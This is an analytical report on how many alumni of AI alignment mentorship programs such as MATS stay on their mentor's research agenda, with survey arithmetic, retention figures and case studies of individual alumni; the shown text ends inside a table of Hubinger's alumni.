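# Whether alumni of alignment research programs stay on their mentor's agenda

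## Mentored alignment programs and what counts as staying on an agenda

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and forecasting. People often enter both fields through mentored research programs, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project under someone who already works in the field. The main example in this report is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which by its own count has had 631 participants since late 2021.

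A research agenda is a line of work with its own questions, methods and some reason to think the answers will help. Participants in mentored alignment programs, whom MATS now calls fellows and until recently called scholars, usually work on their mentor's agenda during the program. Afterwards, they may stay in AI safety without staying on that agenda. For example, an alumnus who leaves a mentor's interpretability project to design model evaluations for a government institute has stayed in the field but left the agenda. The retention rate is the share of alumni who stay in the field, and programs publish it readily (MATS currently gives 75%). They rarely publish the persistence rate, which is the share who stay on their mentor's agenda.

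### From application to first job

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more of seven tracks, which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines as broad research areas. The tracks include Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Those who advance apply to streams within the tracks. Each stream is a group of fellows working under one mentor or mentoring team, organized around a research agenda. Streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process uses the rankings to produce a single offer. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Admission is competitive, with about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions. Fellows therefore tend to arrive with some prior interest in the mentor's agenda, which complicates any claim about the mentor's influence.

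The main program lasts ten to twelve weeks, full-time, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. Fellow and mentor typically scope the project together in the early weeks, according to MATS (2026). Fellows submit a research plan around the midpoint and present their results at a closing symposium.

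MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes streams that vary widely in how much of the project the mentor decides. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom, including to pursue ideas the mentor hasn't considered. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, mentor and fellow choose a project that suits both the center's goals and the fellow's preferences, and most fellows work on more than one project.

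The Anthropic stream is harder to classify because its mentors, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, work on subjects as different as AI control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model from doing damage) and model welfare. Mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows try some out and state their preferences, and whoever pitched the chosen project becomes the primary mentor. Since the stream has no single agenda, it makes sense to compare alumni's later work with their primary mentor's agenda.

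After the main program, fellows may apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters of them continue into one. Afterward, some alumni take jobs at AI companies, nonprofits or government institutes. Others start or resume a degree, work as independent researchers on grants, or found organizations, and some find no position in the field. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, one respondent was back in a PhD at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another had applied for AI safety positions for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

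### Whose topic the fellow works on

Eight other programs are relevant to this report. They differ in length, location, and who supplies the research topic, and the last of these matters most for whether alumni stay on their mentor's agenda.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program that offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. It recruits mentors partly by promising them help with their own projects, so the topic starts out as the mentor's. The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its mentors also pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. This figure doesn't measure whether fellows stayed on their mentor's agenda, because Anthropic's mentors work on topics ranging from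 interpretability to security, and the company can hire a fellow to work on a quite different agenda.

At LASR Labs, in London, teams of three or four spend thirteen weeks writing a paper under a supervisor. LASR Labs says many alumni have continued working with their supervisors, which is close to staying on their agenda, but it gives no number. The Astra Fellowship is a five-month program at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. In *Astra Fellowship*, Constellation says it expects many fellows to join participating organizations, which include the mentors' employers. Pivotal is a nine-week program in London in which fellows work with an external mentor. It has 129 alumni and tells applicants that a strong match with a specific mentor can matter more than their general background.

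The remaining three programs give the fellow's own interests more weight. PIBBSS, whose parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, takes researchers from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology for about three months. Each works with a mentor on a project that connects their field to AI safety. ERA, a ten-week program in Cambridge, pairs fellows with mentors only after accepting them, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, and the mentor helps with the fellow's research agenda. GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, hosts fellows in London for three months. They choose their own topic and get input from a supervisor, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

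A GovAI alumna who is still on her fellowship topic two years later has stayed with something she brought or chose herself, while a SPAR alumnus who does the same has adopted part of his mentor's agenda. A persistence rate that pools the two has no clear meaning, even if every entry in it is correct.

Some people also attend more than one program. Naci Cankaya, for example, researched AI hardware under Aaron Scher at SPAR and Mauricio Baker at MATS, according to MATS. Someone with two mentors can stay on one mentor's agenda and leave the other's, so it seems best to count each fellow-mentor pair separately.

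### Four outcomes

At any given date after the program, an alumnus is in one of four positions.

Alumni count as staying on their mentor's agenda if they continue its work, whoever employs them. For example, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, on a scenario of how AI development might unfold. According to Constellation, that scenario became *AI 2027*, and they went on to co-found the AI Futures Project with him.

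Alumni may instead switch to another agenda within alignment research. Jesse Hoogland joined a MATS stream on deceptive AI, where Evan Hubinger was his mentor. While there, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He now directs Timaeus, which focuses on developmental interpretability, an agenda that grew out of conferences he helped organize.

Others leave research but stay in AI safety, moving into policy, operations or field-building (recruiting, training and funding other people). Kay Kozaronek, also a MATS alumnus, now works on an organization that brings diplomats together with AI safety specialists.

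The last group leaves AI safety. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was a postdoc working on topics unrelated to alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Judged by occupation, this respondent had left the field, though perhaps not permanently.

Some alumni are hard to classify. In the same survey, three categorized their work as AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. Two of them described jobs in pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also mentioned alignment. People in the field disagree about whether safety-minded staff who do ordinary engineering at an AI company have left AI safety.

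The larger difficulty is that the surveys don't distinguish alumni who stayed on their mentor's agenda from those who left it for another. MATS asked alumni what kind of work they did, with options such as working on alignment or control and doing alignment research independently, and both groups would tick the same box. A 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents has the same gap, at least in the unsigned analysis of MATS data, which sorts the answers by type of employer, publications and funding. Even the free-text answers seldom show whether someone stayed on the agenda. One alumnus wrote in 2024 of joining Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. MATS published the answer without naming the alumnus's mentor, so a reader cannot tell whether this work continued the mentor's agenda.

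### Project, agenda, area

"Staying" is also ambiguous about how much the work may change. Suppose Ines spends her fellowship on steering vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activity that a researcher adds while the model runs to change its behavior. Her project uses them to make a model more honest, and her mentor's agenda is to control models through such interventions. Two years later, Ines trains sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once. Researchers hope each component will correspond to something a person can understand.

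| Level | During the program | Two years later | Has she stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Honesty by steering vectors | Training sparse autoencoders | No |
| Agenda | Controlling models by intervening on their internals | Breaking internal activity into understandable parts | No |
| Area | Interpretability | Interpretability | Yes |

All three answers are correct. The answer about the agenda is the least certain because it depends on why Ines wants the autoencoders. If she wants to find better directions to steer with, a reader could reasonably count her as still on her mentor's agenda. Two people classifying the same hundred alumni would probably agree about most projects and areas but disagree about a fair number of agendas.

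A fellow who stays on her project normally also stays on her mentor's agenda, and one who stays on the agenda also stays in the area. Persistence by area is therefore normally at least as high as persistence by agenda, which is at least as high as persistence by project. The exception is a fellow whose project was outside the mentor's agenda from the start, as can happen in streams that allow wide latitude. She can continue her project for years without ever working on the mentor's agenda.

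MATS's own terms match these levels only in part. A stream corresponds roughly to an agenda, but a track is much wider than an area, as the term is used here. The Empirical track contains interpretability, AI control, evaluations and several other areas, so a fellow could change area completely without leaving the track. A single area can also be very large. MATS reported at the time that interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 program. When half a cohort works in one area, finding an alumnus there later is weak evidence of attachment to any particular mentor.

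### The persistence rate and its denominators

With a level fixed, the persistence rate is a simple fraction:

persistence rate = alumni working on the mentor's agenda at the date of measurement ÷ alumni in the comparison group at that date

The share of alumni who stay on their mentor's agenda depends heavily on whether the comparison group is all alumni or only those still doing alignment research, and on the date of the count. The counts below are invented and assume a single cohort of 100 alumni whose careers have been traced in full.

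| | Six months after the program | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| On the mentor's agenda | 60 | 24 |
| On another alignment agenda | 20 | 36 |
| In AI safety, outside research | 8 | 20 |
| Outside AI safety | 12 | 20 |
| Persistence among all alumni | 60% | 24% |
| Persistence among those still in alignment research | 75% | 40% |
| Retention in AI safety | 88% | 80% |

The persistence rate of this one cohort therefore ranges from 24% to 75%, even before changing the level at which persistence is measured. Suppose half of the 36 people on other agendas at three years are still in their mentor's area. Persistence by area is then 42 out of 100, or 42 out of the 60 still in research (70%). Retention, meanwhile, has barely changed. A program could truthfully report retention every year while most of its alumni drifted off the agendas they trained on.

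The right denominator depends on the question. A funder who wants to know how many lasting contributors an agenda gains for each fellow trained should divide by all alumni. Someone studying how researchers choose among agendas has reason to divide by those still in research, but this excludes people who may have left because of doubts about the agenda. If a fellow loses faith in the mentor's approach and moves into policy as a result, excluding them raises the retention rate. Surveys add a third denominator, the alumni who replied, who were 46% of those eligible in MATS's 2024 survey.

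The measurement date matters partly because many fellows are still on extension funding six months after the main program, finishing the project they began with their mentor. A measurement taken then mostly shows that the project isn't finished. Later on, people can move more than once. Thomas Larsen had two mentors at MATS, John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter. According to MATS, he continued his MATS work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. He would count as staying on the agenda while at MIRI, as having left research while at the Center for AI Policy, and as having switched agendas today, if forecasting counts as alignment research.

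A snapshot of all alumni on a single day is also flawed because it mixes people who have just finished with people several years out. One cohort at each of the two dates in the table gives a combined 84 persisters among 200 alumni, or 42%. Adding a second recent cohort that behaves exactly like the first raises the figure to 144 among 300, or 48%, although nobody has behaved differently. This matters for MATS because it is growing quickly. It counted 446 fellows when it opened applications for summer 2026 and counts 631 participants now, and it has moved to three cohorts a year. Persistence rates from different years are comparable only if each cohort is measured the same length of time after its program.

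### When the mentor moves

A mentor's agenda can change, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Mentors change their minds, change employers and follow the field as other researchers do, so an alumnus who stays with a mentor can still leave the original agenda.

Johannes Treutlein has left the agenda he worked on with his mentor in summer 2022, but his work is much closer to what his mentor does now. Hubinger, then at MIRI, mentored him at MATS that summer, and the two co-authored *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper about getting safe and useful work out of models that make predictions. Treutlein went on to a PhD at Berkeley and since 2024 has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which probes whether safety measures hold up. By 2024 Hubinger had also moved to Anthropic and was leading a team working on model organisms.

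Sometimes a fellow stays on the agenda after the mentor leaves it. Suppose that Ines's mentor switches from steering vectors to AI control a year after the program, while another fellow from the same stream keeps working on steering at a university. A classifier that identifies the mentor's agenda from their current web page would count that fellow as having left it, even though the fellow is still doing the original work.

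It can be unclear what a mentor's agenda is, even over a short period. Hubinger mentored Treutlein's work on predictive models and the stream on deceptive AI, but his fellows of 2022 and 2023 also included Marius Hobbhahn, who published on mechanistic interpretability, and Nina Panickssery, whose paper was on steering a language model. One could describe this work as a single broad agenda, in which case almost any later career in technical alignment looks like persistence, or as four narrow ones, in which case a fellow's next paper looks like a departure.

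The more workable convention is to define the agenda as it stood during the fellow's program, narrowly enough that a fellow could leave it without leaving the area, and to record separately whether mentor and alumnus still work together. For example, Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris during Astra and now runs a team at Redwood Research, where Constellation also lists Shlegeris. Bhatt's job shows a lasting tie to his mentor's organization, but telling whether he is also still on the agenda of his fellowship requires looking at the content of his research.

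## How many alumni stay in alignment research at all

Alumni who leave AI safety nearly always leave their mentor's agenda as well, so the persistence rate can't be much higher than the retention rate. The published retention figures for MATS fall between 75% and 80%, but they cover different groups of alumni and define staying differently, so they don't necessarily confirm one another.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

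In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those eligible. When asked about their current work, 49% chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% chose "conducting alignment research independently". In total, 78% of respondents (56 people) were still doing some kind of alignment work.

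This figure may understate how many respondents stayed in AI safety. Someone who had moved into AI policy or field-building would probably have chosen neither option, so some of the other 16 respondents may have left research but not the field. Several respondents were planning or considering such moves. One planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering governance because so few people there have technical knowledge. A third meant to finish a current project and then choose between technical research and less direct work, such as grantmaking or helping to run a program like MATS.

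The 21 independent researchers are harder to interpret because they could include both people with a year's grant and people living on savings between applications, and only the first group has a reasonably secure place in the field. When MATS asked what support would be valuable, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. If everyone answered that question, that is 28 people, at least 12 of whom must have been among the 56 doing alignment work. A fair number of the alumni who had stayed were therefore still looking for a position or expected to look for one soon.

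Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. At most about 25 people found jobs this way, fewer than the 35 who were working or interning on alignment. The others presumably entered the field in other ways, such as through a degree program or by starting their own organization. MATS also reported that 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. That figure isn't a second measure of retention, because it includes work published during the program.

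MATS pooled alumni from the first cohort, who had finished about two years earlier, with alumni from later cohorts, including summer 2023, who had been out for less than a year. The 78% figure therefore covers at most the first two years after the program, and the share at five years could be considerably lower.

Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS first published this figure as 7%, or five people. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed a program before winter 2023–24. Two more were within scope but replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, explained the correction in a comment collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. Adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but he considered this misleading because MATS had also left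 out several other alumni who replied late.

Because the figure depends on so few people, it is also sensitive to how each of them reads the question. Besides the two alumni in pretraining at Anthropic, MATS eventually listed one other person under capabilities. MATS said this person was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would call safety work. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally chose the alignment option, and some also chose capabilities.

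### What the missing replies could change

More than half of the alumni didn't answer the survey. If 72 replies were 46% of those eligible, there were about 157 eligible alumni, and about 85 did not reply. Nobody learned from the survey what those 85 were doing, but simple arithmetic limits how far they could move the result. If *r* is the share of non-respondents who were still doing alignment work, then:

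share of all alumni in alignment work = (56 + 85*r*) ÷ 157

| Non-respondents still in alignment work | All alumni still in alignment work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The true share was therefore between about 36% and 90%. A stricter definition that counts only the 35 people who were working or interning, and not independent researchers, gives bounds of 22% and 76%.

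Neither 36% nor 90% is a credible estimate of the share of alumni still in alignment research. The share would be 36% only if all 85 non-respondents had stopped doing alignment work, and 90% only if non-respondents were more likely than respondents to have stayed in the field.

The share of all alumni still doing alignment work is probably somewhat below 78%. Someone who has left for an unrelated job has little reason to complete a questionnaire about alignment publications and career plans, and may no longer read email from the program. The gap needn't be large, though, since alumni with demanding jobs at AI companies also skip surveys, while those who hope for a job lead or an introduction have a reason to reply. If between 40% and 80% of the non-respondents were still doing alignment work, the share among all alumni was between 57% and 79%. The 40% and 80% are guesses, but the resulting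 range seems a fairer reading of the survey than 78% alone.

### The 80% figure

MATS could reduce this uncertainty by looking alumni up. In 2024, Kidd wrote that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. MATS's later figures may draw on that work.

In a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving, which he thought was a fine situation to be in. Counting these researchers is a reasonable way to measure retention, but it means the 80% includes people whose place in the field lasts as long as their current grant.

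The 446 is probably the wrong denominator. MATS's autumn 2025 call for applications also gave a figure of 80%, but only for alumni who graduated before 2025. It said that 75 of the 98 fellows in the most recent program were continuing into a six-month extension. Most of those 75 would still have been on extension when Kidd spoke, so they would not yet have had permanent jobs. If the 446 includes them, 357 of the other 371 fellows (96%) would need permanent jobs in AI safety to reach 80% overall, which is hard to believe. The figure for pre-2025 alumni avoids this problem because it excludes the fellows on extension.

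When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it wrote that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", but it did not say which graduation dates the figure covered. The 75% that MATS gives today may cover a different group, so the apparent five-point drop is weak evidence that alumni have become more likely to leave the field.

A real decline would not be surprising, however. In the interview, Kidd cited an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year. MATS's count of participants has since risen by 41% in less than a year. Kidd also described employers who have money and want to hire but find that most candidates fall short. A new hire has to be good enough to justify the time spent managing them, and growing teams want people who can soon lead others. In his view, this is why many people who do a moderate amount of retraining can't get hired. Alumni of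 2026 may face a harder job market than alumni of 2022 did, and may not stay in the field at the same rate.

Kidd's figure has an uncertain denominator, but it helps estimate how many of the alumni who didn't reply to the 2024 survey stayed in the field. If 80% of 446 fellows stayed in AI safety, about 89 did not. In the worst case, all 89 were among the 157 alumni of the first four programs, which would leave 68 of the 157, or 43%, still in the field. If instead the later cohorts lost one fellow in ten, 62% of the first four cohorts would still be there. If the 80% applies only to people who graduated before 2025, fewer people left in total and the worst-case share is higher. These results cover AI safety as a whole, almost two years after the survey, and depend on MATS having traced its alumni accurately. Even so, they make the low end of the 36% to 90% range hard to defend.

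### What the others do

Kidd didn't say in the interview what the remaining 20% of alumni do. He thought about 98% were employed, which would leave 18% working outside AI safety and 2% without work.

Some of the 18% work on capabilities. In an online discussion of whether MATS supplies researchers for capabilities work, one commenter puts the ratio of MATS alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles at 8 to 1. The commenter cites MATS's long-run career data and refers to "our alumni", so is probably someone at MATS. If the ratio applies to the same people as Kidd's 80%, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities and about 8% do something else. If the ratio leaves out independent researchers, the capabilities share is lower.

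Ten percent is far more than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey, where one of 72 respondents reported working on capabilities. If a tenth of all alumni had been working on capabilities then, and respondents were a random sample, about seven would have said so, and the chance of one or fewer doing so would be less than 1%. Alumni may have moved into capabilities work after 2024, or those already doing it may have been less inclined to answer a survey from an AI safety program. MATS, working from job titles, may also count some people under capabilities who would describe their own work as safety. These explanations could all be true at once, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

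The commenter believes that MATS would do more good than harm even at a much worse ratio, breaking even at around one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers. They argue that safety has so few researchers that each additional one makes a larger difference. Another participant objects that some alignment work mainly helps developers build more capable systems. If so, the ratio overstates how many alumni work on safety. Whichever of them is right, an alumnus who now does capabilities work has in most cases left the mentor's agenda, so the ratio is still some evidence about persistence.

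### Profiles from nine programs

The broadest data come from an analysis done outside the programs, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He reviewed 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS, Apart Labs, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Talos Network (which trains people for AI policy careers) and Tarbell (which trains journalists). He estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

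Clay rightly presents the 80% as a rough indication rather than a conclusion. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers found the number surprisingly high.

Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which probably pushes his figure up. His 218 MATS profiles are about half the number of fellows Kidd gave in January 2026. People who still work in AI safety have good reason to list a selective fellowship in the field, but someone who has become a data analyst at a bank may leave it out. The dataset also includes some current participants, who have not left yet.

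MATS found a similar rate among its own alumni, which somewhat reassured Clay. This supports his estimate less than it seems to, because a third of his profiles are from MATS. For the average to reach 80%, the other eight programs together would need to retain people about as well as MATS does, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all of them did.

Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. This is consistent with the ratio of 8 to 1 for MATS, because several of the nine programs train people for policy or journalism, and their alumni are unlikely to build models. If all 30 came from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its profiles, so a rate of 10% at MATS is possible. Some of the 30 may work in policy or operations, which Clay's estimate does not distinguish from capabilities research.

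Clay found that 11.1% of the people in his dataset took another fellowship after the one for which he included them. This is his most solid finding, because identifying a fellowship on a profile takes much less judgment than deciding whether a job counts as AI safety.

| Program | Profiles | Took another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
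| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 11.1% |

The rows add up to more than 647, presumably because some people attended two of the nine programs. The smaller programs have too few profiles for their percentages to mean much (at PIBBSS, 9.7% is three people). The difference between ERA (17 of 84 people) and MATS (15 of 218) is more substantial. Clay suggests that ERA works partly as a feeder for other fellowships, while MATS tends to come later in a career. In his data, 15.1% of MATS fellows had already done another fellowship, compared with 9.5% at ERA. The true figures are probably higher, since people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn.

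Clay thought it inefficient for so many alumni to take a second fellowship. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship combines mentorship with funding for a career change, and that some people need six months of it rather than three. These alumni make the retention rate harder to interpret, because they are still in AI safety but only have a temporary place in a training program and may yet fail to find a job. They also usually have a new mentor. Clay counted 13 people who had done both MATS and SPAR, nine who had done MATS and AI Safety Camp, another program for newcomers, and six who had done MATS and ERA. They all stayed in the field while changing programs, and many will have changed research topics too.

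### Why retention cannot stand in for persistence

Neither Clay's dataset nor MATS's 2024 survey records whether alumni continued their mentor's agenda, so both can only give an upper limit. In the 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, so at most 78% could have been on their mentor's agenda. The share could also have been close to zero, if nearly all of them had switched.

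There is no reason to expect retention and persistence to rise and fall together, so a program with high retention can't be assumed to have high persistence. Suppose 100 fellows finish a program, 60 continue their mentor's agenda, and the other 40 have lost interest in it. If all 40 leave AI safety, retention is 60%, and everyone still in research is on their mentor's agenda. If the program instead helps 30 of the 40 find another agenda that suits them better, retention rises to 90%, but persistence among those still in research falls from 100% to 67%. The program looks much better by retention, the measure funders usually see, but the number of fellows on their mentor's agenda is still 60.

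MATS does a good deal to make such switches possible. In one comment, Kidd described an experience he considers common there, in which a fellow who doesn't know what to work on tries something that a fair number of experts think worthwhile, learns that subfield deeply, and picks up a shallow understanding of a dozen others from peers. He thinks this is good. In the podcast interview, he added that seminars and contact between streams quickly broaden what fellows know. After three months among people working on other agendas, a fellow is better placed to move to one of them and has more reasons to stay in the field if the first agenda disappoints.

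Kidd himself counts as a success in a retention rate, because he has worked in AI safety ever since he took part in the MATS pilot, but in a persistence rate he counts as someone who left both his mentor's agenda and research. According to the profile of him in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, John Wentworth mentored him in the pilot. During the research phase, Kidd sent one of the organizers a document on how to improve the program, and the organizers invited him to join them. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

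MATS already knows who mentored each alumnus, but to measure how many stay on their mentor's agenda, it would also need to know what each one works on now. By autumn 2025, it counted more than 200 alumni at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Knowing where alumni work isn't enough, because Anthropic, for one, pursues many agendas at once.

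## What the records of individual mentors show

For some alumni, both their employer and the topic of their later work are public. Alex Turner has mentored MATS fellows since early 2023. His web page about his stream, Team Shard, lists four former fellows and where they went next. For three of the four, later papers and employers' pages show fairly clearly whether they stayed on the agenda they worked on with him.

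### Team Shard's alumni

Lisa Thiergart joined Turner's stream in the winter of 2022–23, when his fellows were working on activation steering, which means controlling a model with steering vectors. They used it to change what GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model, wrote. Thiergart went on to MIRI as a research lead. Kidd, in a comment on MATS's retrospective of its winter 2023–24 program, associates her with MIRI's new focus on technical governance, the technical side of making and enforcing rules for AI. She has since become a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers. She still works in AI safety, but no longer on her original project, on Turner's agenda or in its area.

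Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler were fellows in summer 2024, when the stream worked on gradient routing. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. In gradient routing, researchers block parts of the gradient so that chosen data change only a chosen part of the network. If everything a model learns about dangerous biology ends up in one small region, developers can delete that region afterward. Cloud was lead author of the original paper. *Gradient Routing* (2024) presents the method as a general way to give networks useful internal structure. In one experiment, the researchers split a small image model's internal representation into two halves with separate features.

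Both men now work at Anthropic, and both are co-authors of a December 2025 paper that improves the method, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reserve a few of a model's components for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved components. When the model trains on text labeled harmless, the researchers switch those components off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved components to zero. They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than one trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles. The method slowed training by about 6%.

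This paper meets each part of the definition for being on the same agenda as the 2024 one. The question is still how to confine a capability to one part of the model so that it can be removed, the method is a variant of the earlier one, and the reason for thinking it helps is the same. Developers can't label all their training data correctly, and a filter lets through whatever the labels miss. With gradient routing, even unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved components, so deleting those components still removes much of what the model learned from that text.

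The paper is weaker evidence about how Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler spend most of their time. Igor Shilov, then in the Anthropic Fellows program, was the lead author, and two other researchers supervised. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler are among the five authors listed alphabetically between Shilov and the supervisors. There is more evidence about Cloud, because MATS's *Team Shard* gives gradient routing as an example of his current interests. He has also led work on a different subject, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Goldman-Wetzler's classification is based only on this paper.

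The fourth alumnus, Luke Marks, accepted work with Redwood Research after the summer 2025 program. Redwood is best known for AI control, but Turner doesn't say what Marks works on there or which project he worked on in the stream.

| Alumnus | Agenda during the fellowship | Later work | Same project? | Same agenda? | Same area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Thiergart | Activation steering | Technical governance, then AI security | No | No | No |
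| Alex Cloud | Gradient routing | Anthropic, including a new version of gradient routing | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | Gradient routing | Anthropic, including a new version of gradient routing | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Luke Marks | Unknown | Redwood Research, topic unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Persistence by agenda is therefore 50% if Marks changed agendas and 75% if he didn't. Neither number is good evidence about Team Shard as a whole, because Turner chose these four for a page that invites people to apply, to show that his mentees "now fill impactful roles".

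The summer 2024 cohort shows how much the persistence rate can depend on which fellows are counted. A team photo on Turner's page shows four fellows from that summer: Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Joseph Miller. Only Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler, who went to Anthropic, are on the list of successes. Both stayed on the agenda, so the rate is 100% among the listed fellows but could be as low as 50% among all four. Miller co-wrote a survey of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, with Sharkey, Chughtai and 26 others. The topic is close to the area of his fellowship, but a survey with contributors from across the field is poor evidence of anyone's main line of work. Turner doesn't say what Wybitul does now.

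The uncertainty is far larger for the stream's whole history. Turner has mentored at least six cohorts. If each had four fellows, a guess based on the one photo, there would be 24 alumni, of whom two are known to have stayed on the agenda and one to have left it. The share who stayed could then be anywhere from 8% to 96%. The most recent fellows wouldn't narrow this range. Boyd Kane, for example, describes himself as an extension fellow with Turner and Cloud, so he would count as staying only because his fellowship isn't over.

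Turner's list may not overstate persistence. He included Thiergart, who left his area entirely, so he doesn't seem to have picked people for continuing his work. The four people he listed all have jobs that applicants would find impressive.

### Which of Turner's agendas?

The table classifies alumni by comparing their work with what the stream was doing during their fellowship, because Turner has changed agendas several times. Until mid-2022, he worked on penalizing AI systems for side effects and on a mathematical theory of when they would seek power. That year he and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, the idea that a trained system has many goals that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed goal. At the end of 2022 he turned to experiments, and steering vectors followed within weeks. His fellows moved on to gradient routing in 2024, while he began training models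 at Google DeepMind to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as hints about what the user believes. He is now independent and, according to MATS, works on "training invariants into model behavior".

Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler are still doing the gradient routing work they did with Turner in summer 2024, so both have stayed on his agenda if that work defines it. If his present work defines it, both have probably left. They may never have been on it if the agenda is shard theory, which gives the stream its name.

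Thiergart counts as having left the agenda on any of these comparisons, but Turner has largely left activation steering too. After trying to improve the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models with steering vectors, he conceded that he had been wrong to be excited about that direction. An alumnus who still worked on steering today would be closer to the 2023 agenda than Turner, who popularized it.

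MATS's description of Team Shard is too broad to serve as the agenda. It covers creating "qualitatively new methods and fields of inquiry" and any conceptually motivated experimental work that makes advanced AI safer, which includes most technical alignment research.

Cloud became a co-mentor of the stream in early 2025, a few months after finishing his own fellowship, so it is also unclear which mentor's agenda to compare with the work of fellows since then. Alex Infanger, a fellow in the first co-mentored cohort, writes on Turner's page that he worked closely with Cloud, who has continued to support his career. It would make more sense to compare Infanger's later work with Cloud's agenda than with Turner's. Cloud himself was the lead author on gradient routing while still a fellow, so he may have stayed on an agenda that was as much his as his mentor's.

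### Hubinger, Nanda and Wentworth

Other mentors don't publish lists like Turner's, but MATS profiles 13 alumni on its front page, and some profiles name a mentor. Four of the 13 worked with Hubinger, one with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and one with Wentworth, who works on alignment theory. Kidd, whose mentor was also Wentworth, is a seventh case.

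| Alumnus | Mentor | Work during the fellowship | Current work | Same agenda? | Same area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | Hubinger | Safe use of predictive models | Alignment stress-testing | No | Unclear |
| Jesse Hoogland | Hubinger | Deceptive AI | Developmental interpretability | No | No |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Hubinger | Mechanistic interpretability | Evaluations | No | No |
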